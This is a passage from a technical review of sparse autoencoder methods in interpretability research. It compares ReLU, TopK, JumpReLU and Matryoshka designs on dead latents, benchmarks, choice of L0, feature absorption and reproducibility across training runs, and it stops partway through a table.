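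The cluster therefore seems to come from the SAE's training rather than from rare features in the subject model. It may not appear in the same form in other SAEs, since Gao and colleagues saw only one peak in the frequencies of their TopK latents. AuxK may partly explain this single peak, because it keeps training any latent that has not activated for 10 million tokens.

### Dead latents when few may be active

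AuxK works less well when k is small. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained TopK SAEs with AuxK on GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, varying k from 16 to 256 and the number of latents from 2,048 to 16,384. When k was small, dead latents took much longer to revive, especially in large dictionaries, and in some dictionaries they never all revived. In the sparser SAEs, adding latents had no measurable effect on the error, perhaps because too many of the extra latents stayed dead.

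*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a similar problem in 4,096-latent SAEs trained on synthetic data with known features. At an L0 of 15, the lowest in the tested range of 15 to 45, the number of dead latents rose in BatchTopK SAEs despite AuxK. These latents still activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as live. The paper suggests that training had settled into a poor local minimum.

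The problem was worse in Matryoshka SAEs, which must reconstruct x from each of several nested parts of the dictionary, here the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. Standard AuxK trains every dead latent on the error left by the full dictionary. This gives a poor signal to a dead latent among the first 128, because its own part of the dictionary leaves a much larger error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore computed a separate auxiliary loss for each part, using the dead latents that the part adds. This left fewer dead latents and improved the SAEs, most clearly at low L0, but did not completely solve the problem.

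In the same experiments, dead latents were not a problem for SAEs with an L1 penalty, even without an auxiliary loss, as long as λ rose gradually over the first third of training. But these SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so the result is weak evidence about dictionaries with millions. Templeton and colleagues also raised λ gradually when training dictionaries of that size, and most of their latents still died.

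## ReLU and TopK compared on the same activations

A fair comparison of ReLU and TopK SAEs uses the same training vectors, number of training tokens, number of latents m, and L0.

The number of latents has to match because a larger dictionary can encode more information with the same number of active latents. The choice of which k latents to activate carries information about the vector, and doubling m adds roughly k bits. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare dictionaries of different sizes by their error. L0 has to match because extra active latents generally lower the error under any activation function. Since λ does not set L0 directly, Gao and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs that ended up at various L0 values and interpolated between them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a target.

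A plot of error against L0 can be used to compare SAEs at the same L0 or at the same error. In the λ sweep on a four-layer transformer described earlier, the ReLU SAEs had an FVU of 0.163 at an L0 of 33 and 0.095 at an L0 of 82. Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 33 reached an FVU of 0.12. Its error would be about a quarter lower than the ReLU SAE's at the same L0, and a ReLU SAE would need about 55 active latents to match it. The two curves can also cross, so a comparison at one L0 may not hold at another. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) recommends training several SAEs of each type with L0 between 20 and 200.

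### Error and prediction loss

Gao and colleagues found that, with 32,768 latents, TopK gave a lower error than ReLU at the same L0 and did about as well as Gated SAEs. When they fixed L0 at 128 and increased the number of latents, the error fell faster for TopK than for ReLU, so the gap between them grew.

TopK's advantage was larger still in next-token loss, measured after replacing the residual stream of GPT-2 small with the reconstructions. Even when a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE had the same squared error at an L0 of 128, GPT-2 small predicted better with the TopK reconstruction, so squared error understates the difference between them.

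Neither result shows that TopK's latents are better. Anthropic points out that removing shrinkage could greatly reduce the error without changing the learned directions. The refinement test described earlier suggests that shrinkage explains only part of the difference between ReLU and TopK, but it doesn't show whether TopK's latents are more meaningful.

### Probes and token patterns

Gao and colleagues tested the latents themselves in two ways. The first test used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on properties such as sentiment and language. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and kept the best one. TopK SAEs generally scored better than ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream. The classifiers used each latent's pre-activation, so the difference can't come from which values ReLU or TopK sets to zero. It suggests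 that TopK training finds somewhat better encoder directions, though Gao and colleagues describe the measure as "quite noisy".

The second test measured how well short token patterns predict when a latent is active. The method, Neuron to Graph, starts with a text that activates the latent and finds the shortest ending of that text that still activates it at half strength or more. It then substitutes a wildcard for any token that makes no difference. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the patterns predict, and precision is the share of the patterns' matches on which the latent is active. If a latent responds to "stop" only in "don't stop" and "can't stop", the pattern "stop" has perfect recall but poor precision.

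At the same m and a similar L0, patterns for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of patterns for ReLU latents and slightly lower precision (over 0.9 times as high). For example, if a ReLU latent's pattern had a hypothetical recall of 0.30 and precision of 0.60, the values for a TopK latent's pattern would be about 0.45 and 0.54. The F1 score, which combines the two, would rise from 0.40 to 0.49.

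Gao and colleagues conclude that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. A ReLU latent can be weakly active on many tokens that don't fit its main pattern, and each of these activations lowers recall. TopK removes many of these weak activations because other latents score higher. The test is less informative about abstract latents, since Neuron to Graph can only find very simple patterns.

### Anthropic's replication

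Anthropic also measured reconstruction error in its June 2024 comparison of TopK and Gated SAEs with its own ReLU SAEs. It had spent more effort optimising the ReLU recipe, and its TopK runs lacked the AuxK loss. The TopK and Gated SAEs still had clearly lower error than the ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and differed little from each other.

The counts of frequent latents, given earlier for the Gated and ReLU SAEs, were also high for TopK:

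| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| ReLU with L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The TopK SAE with k = 20 had about half as many active latents per token as the ReLU SAE, but eight times as many latents that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens. Rare latents made up most of the ReLU SAE's L0 of 38. L0 is the sum of all the latents' frequencies, and even if the 13 most frequent latents were active on every token, the 360 latents in the last column could contribute only about 16 to that sum.

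Anthropic's blind rating of 100 latents found no clear difference in quality. Scorers used two five-point scales, one for how consistently a latent's examples fitted a pattern and one for how complex the pattern was. They saw only the stronger activations, because weak ones look different enough in TopK and Gated SAEs to reveal which kind of SAE they came from. The rating therefore excluded the weak activations, which probably caused the difference in recall in Gao and colleagues' pattern test, so the two results are compatible.

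An automated test covered 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs. A language model described each latent and predicted its activations from the description, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The TopK SAE with k = 20 scored as well as a ReLU SAE with λ = 10, which had a much higher error. Anthropic cautions that fewer weak activations may make the prediction task easier.

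### A small test with known features

Synthetic data can show whether latents match the true features, because the experimenter knows what those are. In July 2026, Bal trained a tiny network to compress 32 features into 8 numbers, with each feature present 5% of the time. The network represented 22 features and dropped the 10 least important. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed vectors, using three random seeds per setting. A feature counted as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with a decoder direction was at least 0.90.

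| Method | L0 | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |

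TopK has lower error than ReLU throughout, but its recovery is clearly better only at the lowest L0. The SAE with k = 13 has the lowest error in the table and the worst recovery. Eight well-chosen directions can reconstruct any vector in eight dimensions, so with 13 latents active, sparsity hardly constrains the solution and the SAE can reach low error without learning the true directions.

The 11% figure is not stable, though. When Bal retrained the SAE with k = 13 using single-threaded arithmetic, it recovered 18 of the 22 features, or 82%. The SAE with k = 4 recovered all 22 both times.

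Both SAEs in Bal's refinement test had an L0 of about 4. Refinement raised the L1 SAE's activations but not the TopK SAE's, and it removed 91% of the L1 SAE's error and 65% of the TopK SAE's. Given the errors in the table, this would leave about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK. Shrinkage may therefore explain all of L1's extra error in this toy case, whereas refinement closed only part of the gap in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

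The perfect recovery score includes two of the 22 features for which the matching latent in the k = 4 SAE never activated in 500 samples containing the feature, although the cosine similarity was above 0.999. The tiny network had placed some features in exactly opposite directions. Because the recovery score ignores the sign, it counts one latent as a match for both features in such a pair, but the latent can activate for only one of them. Bal found a similar case in a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 of 83 hand-written concepts had a matching decoder direction, and one of the seven matching latents never activated for its concept.

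The setting is very small, and Bal presents the numbers as a calibration point for an easy case. Here k = 4 is half the number of dimensions, while k = 64 in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions is under 2% of the dimensions.

### Which arrangements of features suit each function

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that ReLU and TopK each suit a different arrangement of concepts in activation space, so neither is better in general. A ReLU latent activates only for inputs on one side of a flat boundary, so on its own it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. JumpReLU has the same limitation, because its threshold only moves the boundary.

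Apart from the effect of the biases, TopK's ranking of latents does not depend on the length of x, so each latent is active in a region made up of wedges that widen outward from the origin. TopK can therefore separate concepts that lie at different angles, even when no flat boundary could. But its fixed k suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the first difference on clusters of points in two dimensions, where each cluster stood for a concept. A straight line could separate only the clusters far from the origin. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a distant cluster, but no latent of either type scored above 0.5 for a cluster near the origin. TopK scored about the same on both kinds of cluster, but rather poorly, so its more flexible regions helped less than the theory suggests.

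The second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated more latents for the clusters with more dimensions. TopK SAEs could not, because k is fixed, and they explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. With k = 32, for example, a TopK SAE would fall short of 80% on the clusters with 62 and 126 dimensions, and would use far more latents than it needs on the cluster with 6. The ReLU SAEs reached 80% on nearly all the clusters at nearly all settings, but when many latents were active, the same latents tended to respond to several clusters.

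A small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar gave similar results. Its residual-stream vectors formed clusters by part of speech, and the clusters differed in dimension. TopK needed a different k to reconstruct each part of speech well. The F1 scores of ReLU latents peaked at a different L0 for each part of speech.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, which scores each latent by the distance between x and a learned point and lets the number of active latents vary. It reached an F1 score of 1 on both kinds of two-dimensional cluster. They present it as an example of fitting the design to the data and do not claim it is the best SAE for every purpose.

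This account may not apply to language models, for two reasons. First, the experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, so each vector belonged to a single cluster, whereas a residual-stream vector is thought to combine many features. Second, the F1 scores measure each latent separately. Zhang and colleagues prove that several ReLU latents together can isolate a concept that no single one can, as long as no other data lie inside the concept's convex hull (the smallest convex region that contains it). This works because several flat boundaries together can enclose a cluster surrounded by others. The proof does not show that training finds such latents.

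### Practical tests

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of SAE on eight tests. They trained more than 200 SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. These are the results for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty in the largest dictionaries for Gemma:

| Test | What it measures | ReLU against the other types |
|---|---|---|
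| Loss recovered | Predictions when the reconstruction replaces x | Worst |
| Absorption | Whether a latent for a general concept fails where a more specific latent takes over | Behind all others |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, but not its language | Behind all others |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing a misleading cue from a classifier by zeroing a few latents | Behind all others |
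| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether zeroing one class's latents harms only that class's classifier | Behind all others |
| Sparse probing | Classifying text with a single latent | Best of all when L0 is above 200 |
| Unlearning | Suppressing knowledge of biology but not of other subjects | Comparable |
| Automated interpretability | Predicting activations from a written description | Not among its five losses |

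TopK had lower error than ReLU and also did better on most of the practical tests, but this pattern did not hold across all seven types. When L0 was below 100, BatchTopK had the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (a variant of the L1 penalty) and ReLU. But Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, came first on five of the eight tests at typical L0 values. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than p-annealing SAEs but did worse on absorption. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a better trade-off between sparsity and error does not reliably improve practical performance.

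Some of these patterns depend on the subject model. In Pythia-160M, the reconstruction results were similar, but the tests with labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly.

The tests vary in quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of the suite's measures, including a newer version of sparse probing, by repeating them with different random seeds, tracking their scores during training and comparing some of them with the truth on synthetic data. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation failed badly. With 500 latents zeroed, scores on both fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

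That removes two of the five tests on which ReLU SAEs lost. The evidence from loss recovered and RAVEL is stronger. RAVEL's overall score hardly changed between repeated runs on the same SAE, and differences as small as 0.004 were reliable. Chanin did not audit absorption, which is meant to diagnose one specific failure. ReLU's win on sparse probing is also uncertain, because two single runs must differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable, and Karvonen and colleagues found that scores fell in a narrow range. The newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and needs a difference of only 0.004. Chanin used it on real activations to compare BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, so we don't yet know whether ReLU's win would hold.

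### Larger tests with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found, on synthetic data, that SAEs with lower reconstruction error can learn worse features. Their data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many of the features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be present only when a more general one is. Among SAEs with 4,096 latents, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite reconstructing poorly. SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder, which chooses latents one at a time, reconstructed well but learned the features badly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the more flexible encoder lowers the error by exploiting the overlap between feature directions.

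*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a different ranking on the same synthetic data. Recovery here is the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest decoder direction.

| Type | Variance explained, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
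| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

In this experiment, plain TopK was best on both measures and Matryoshka was worst on both. The two studies scored recovery differently and used different training settings. These differences may explain why their rankings conflict, and they make it unsafe to generalise from either one. Neither study makes the main comparison, between L1 and plain TopK SAEs, because only Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1 SAEs and only *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* covers plain TopK.

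### What recent releases use

Neither of the large public releases from Google and Alibaba since 2025 uses ReLU with an L1 penalty. McDougall and colleagues chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope 2, Google's dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, because earlier comparisons had found that it gave a slightly better trade-off between L0 and error. They also chose it because JumpReLU training can directly penalise latents that are active too often, a side effect Anthropic had seen in both TopK and Gated SAEs.

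They also changed the penalty so that they could choose L0 in advance, which had been one of TopK's main attractions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,\big(\lVert z \rVert_0 - L^*\big)^2.$$

Here L* is the target number of active latents. With a target of 50, the penalty is 4λ for 60 active latents and 100λ for 100. The penalty pulls L0 towards the target, whereas TopK fixes it. The released SAEs have targets between 10 and 150. He et al. also used JumpReLU for their 2026 Qwen3 dictionaries.

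Decode Research's guide to the SAELens library labels both ReLU with L1 and plain TopK as legacy architectures, though it still recommends the L1 version as a starting point for understanding SAEs. For most uses, it prefers BatchTopK, which it describes as easy to train, and JumpReLU, which it describes as possibly better but trickier. The original JumpReLU loss needs a lot of data to work well, ideally 2 billion tokens or more.

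Plain TopK is still in use. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing SAE latents, lists Alibaba's Qwen-Scope as a May 2026 release. Qwen's model card for the Qwen3-30B-A3B SAEs specifies TopK with k = 100 and 131,072 latents at each of the model's 48 layers. According to the card, sparsity constraints make features less redundant and easier to interpret, which supports using SAEs in general more than it supports TopK.

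## What goes wrong when too few or too many latents are active

The experimenter controls L0 indirectly through λ or directly through k. Researchers comparing SAEs usually treat L0 as a free choice, and prefer the SAE with the lowest error at the same L0. An SAE can have both low error and low L0 and still be useless, because these are only means of finding features.

In the extreme case, which Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 works like a lookup table. To keep the error below 1% of the squared length of x, the one active direction must lie within about 6° of x. Covering every direction in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small that closely would take more than 10⁷⁶⁷ latents. No real dictionary comes near this size, but the extreme case shows that a better trade-off between error and L0 is not always an improvement.

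The latents become dense as L0 approaches d. With 2,048 latents and k = 512, the average latent is active on a quarter of all tokens. Below that range, Gao and colleagues found in tests on GPT-2 small that raising k made latents harder to describe with token patterns. But it also improved single-latent classifiers up to a point, and it reduced the number of next-token scores affected by zeroing one latent.

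### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested what happens when L0 is slightly too low. They built vectors from five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active 40% of the time, so two were active on average, and feature 0 tended to be active with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then set L0 to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average, and started training from the correct directions. Training moved the SAE away from them, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 but none of each other's features.

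The added component was negative when feature 0 tended to be absent while the others were present. There was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated. The component grew as the correlation strengthened and as L0 fell. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

Negative mixing could affect a large number of latents in a language model, because most concepts rarely occur together. In the researchers' example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter direction. Steering the model by adding that latent's direction to the residual stream would then also subtract some of the Harry Potter direction, a combination that does not occur in training.

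A larger experiment used 50 features, with 11 active on average and random correlations between them. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for frequent features were affected most. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true directions, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Anyone choosing between the two from a plot of error against L0 would reject the correct dictionary.

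A low L0 early in training can also do lasting damage. When L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training, the SAE learned the right features. When it started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents stayed wrong. The usual practice of raising λ gradually from zero is safer in this respect, because L0 starts high and falls.

### Why mixing lowers the error

The paper gives an example with two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the remaining 20%. Only one latent may be active on each input. Latent 2 points along feature 2, and the question is where latent 1 should point.

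| Direction of latent 1 | Error when feature 1 is alone | Error when both are present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 × feature 1 + 0.4 × feature 2, scaled to length 1 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The correct direction misses feature 2 completely whenever both features are present. The mixed direction never misses a whole feature, so it has a lower squared error even though it is slightly wrong on every input.

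Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for features at right angles and a TopK SAE with tied weights and no biases. Tilt latent i's direction by a small amount ε towards feature j. Let A be the event that latent i is active and feature j is present but its own latent has missed the cutoff. Then the slope of the expected loss at ε = 0 is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[\,s_i s_j \mid A\,],$$

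where s_i and s_j are the strengths of the two features. On all other inputs the tilt costs only an amount proportional to ε², so a small enough tilt always pays. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum if any input has more than k active features.

This condition is stricter than the experiments suggest. The number of features varies between inputs, so a plain TopK SAE whose k equals the average still drops features on inputs that have more than k. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to carry over to TopK, but their theorem implies that TopK should need a higher k to avoid mixing features.

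The theorem also doesn't explain the negative mixing. Because strengths are positive, the slope is always negative and a positive tilt always helps. The decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out, probably explains it. The bias can supply the average amount of feature 0 that the cutoff removes, so the other latents only have to correct for deviations from that average. If feature 0 is rarer than usual when latent 1 is active, the correction is negative.

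### Looking for a good L0 in language models

If many latents mix in the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert.$$

In the 50-feature experiment, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar curve, and their L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of sparsity coefficients.

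They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. In Gemma, it was high at low L0 but nearly flat over a long range above that. In both models, c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built on a few latents also worked best at about that L0, averaged over more than 100 tasks.

"Sparse but Wrong" estimates that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs it examines have an L0 below 100, so it concludes that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

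### Feature absorption

The two-feature example has an even better solution if latent 2 can also change direction. If latent 1 points along feature 1 and latent 2 points along the sum of both features, one active latent is enough to reconstruct every input with zero error. But latent 1 is then inactive on half the inputs that contain feature 1.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this pattern feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It arises when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". We write s for the direction of "starts with S" and t for the direction of "short", and assume that both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

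| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder rows of latents 1 and 2 | s and t | s − t and t |
| Decoder directions of latents 1 and 2 | s and t | s and s + t |
| Activations on "sun", which contains only s | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short", which contains s + t | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | s + t | s + t |

Both versions reconstruct both words perfectly, but on "short" absorption needs one fewer active latent and lowers the L1 norm from 2 to 1. The saving is a little smaller if decoder directions have unit length. Because s + t has length √2, latent 2 would then need an activation of about 1.41, so the L1 norm would fall from 2 to 1.41.

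A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of its k active latents to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 synthetic features, as well as in SAEs with an L1 penalty. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent sometimes stayed on weakly, at 0.22 instead of 1.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activates instead. Its decoder direction is about a fifth as similar as latent 6510's to the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

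To check whether the model used this contribution, the researchers asked it for the word's first letter. Zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's preference for S. After they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. A person reading latent 6510's strongest examples would not learn that latent 1085 has this effect.

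Changing L0 or the number of latents reduces absorption but does not remove it. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption was more common with fewer active latents and with larger dictionaries. First-letter latents missed many words at low L0 but were usually correct when active. At high L0, they activated on more of the right words but also on wrong ones. No SAE matched the linear probe. The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, since it counts only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates.

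### Nested dictionaries

The nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs give absorption a cost. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors of all the nested groups of latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m_j} \rVert_2^2,$$

where the jth reconstruction uses only the first m_j latents. They also add the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.

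Suppose the smallest group contains latent 1 from the table above but not latent 2. With absorption, latent 1 is inactive on "short", so this group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. Without absorption, latent 1 supplies s and the error is 1. The full dictionary has zero error either way, so absorption now raises the total loss. This protection works only if a group boundary separates the general latent from the specific one. If both are in the smallest group, every reconstruction can use both, and absorption adds no error.

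The researchers trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and groups that started at 2,048. At an L0 of 40, they compared them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the full dictionary more weight in the loss, the subject model's predictions improved but absorption got worse.

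Absorption can appear as a dictionary grows. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general female-words latent that still activated on it.

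Some of the other evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker. They did well on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but Chanin later found both tests unreliable. On models trained only on chess or Othello, they had no clear advantage. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features reappear at different sparsity levels.

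### A larger synthetic benchmark

*SynthSAEBench*, a synthetic benchmark from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, combines correlation and hierarchy. It arranges 10,880 of its 16,384 features in 128 trees. Two features directly below the same general feature, such as "dog" and "bird" below "animal", can't be active together, and the strength of each rises and falls with that of the general feature. Feature frequencies follow a power law, so a few features are common and most are rare. Weak random correlations link features across the trees.

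The researchers used each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to its decoder direction. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 score, peaking at about 0.88, although dead latents lowered their score at low L0. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs came next, with nearly identical scores at L0 values of 20 and 25. For every SAE type, latents detected more of the true activations at higher L0 but also produced more false ones, as in the first-letter tests.

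*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder. With the same features packed into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance, but their F1 scores fell.

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did poorly on every measure when the trees were deeper. But when feature strengths varied widely, the decoder directions of these SAEs matched the true features better than those of any other SAE type. The researchers could not explain this result.

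Linear probes trained on the correct labels reached an F1 score of 0.974, so the information can be read out linearly. The SAEs fail to find it even though every feature in the data is a direction.

### Is there one correct L0?

Synthetic data has a correct L0 by construction, because each feature is either present or absent and the experimenter can count those present. In a language model, a feature's strength may vary continuously down to zero, and the count would then depend on the threshold chosen for treating a feature as present.

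The correct L0 for a layer also depends on the number of latents in the SAE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on their 50-feature data, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. This is the average number active among the 25 most frequent features, which a small dictionary should learn first.

The best L0 may differ between latents in the same dictionary. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the first-letter latents were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, well below the roughly 200 estimated with c_dec. The best L0 also varied by letter and was lowest for rare letters such as z, and Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from the averages. These results come from different SAEs and tests, so they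 don't refute the higher estimate, but they make it hard to treat 200 as a property of the model.

The best number of active latents probably also varies between tokens, which a fixed k doesn't allow for. In the classification tests, JumpReLU SAEs lost less accuracy than BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was high, possibly because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent.

The theorem, the synthetic experiments and the classification tests on two language models all support the claim that L0 can be too low, but the evidence for any particular value is weaker. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using c_dec mainly to rule out clearly wrong values, alongside other tests where labelled data exist. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, starting high and lowering it until c_dec stopped falling. This worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

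## How far the training objective determines the latents

Training runs with the same activation function, dictionary size and L0 can still learn different latents, because they start from random weights and the loss is non-convex. The loss has many local minima, and the starting weights affect which one gradient descent reaches. Some of these minima differ only in the order of the latents. But if the directions are properties of the subject model, two runs that differ only in their random seed should learn the same directions in some order.

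The usual test matches each decoder direction in one SAE with the most similar direction in the other. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, the latent counts as shared. Chance matches are very unlikely at this threshold, because for a random vector in 4,096 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions typically has a similarity below 0.1.

### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter version of the test. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Two smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42%, and across nine runs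 about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

These SAEs were trained on MLP layers. SAEs trained on the residual stream agreed with each other less than the MLP ones did in GPT-2 and SmolLM, though not in Pythia. Agreement fell as the dictionary size or k grew, and rose with longer training. In GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

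Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a written description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Any single run therefore misses some interpretable directions, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up activation space but does not list all the model's features.

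In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that, across several models, layers and SAE types, the latents that reappeared across training runs accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The other latents had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, though, they occupied much the same lower-dimensional subspaces in every run, so they were not pure noise. Two runs may therefore learn the same subspace but represent it with different latent directions. Pooling the distinct latents from several runs produced more stable SAEs without reducing the variance explained.

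### The most important latents agree least

In Delisle and Tan's test on GPT-2, the latents that mattered most to the model were less reproducible than latents chosen at random. They measured each latent's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the model's prediction loss rose. Of the 50 most important latents, 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for a random 50.

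They trace this to massive activations, the extreme values at the first token and a few other tokens. In the middle layers of their ten models, these outliers put 70–99.9% of the residual stream's variance on the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. An SAE has to reconstruct that direction well, but it can do so in many ways.

Suppose the outlier direction is (1, 0, 0) and a token's vector is (14, 0, 0). Here are three exact reconstructions with unit-length decoder directions:

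| Decoder directions | Activations | L1 | Squared error if one latent is zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 14 | 14 | 196 |
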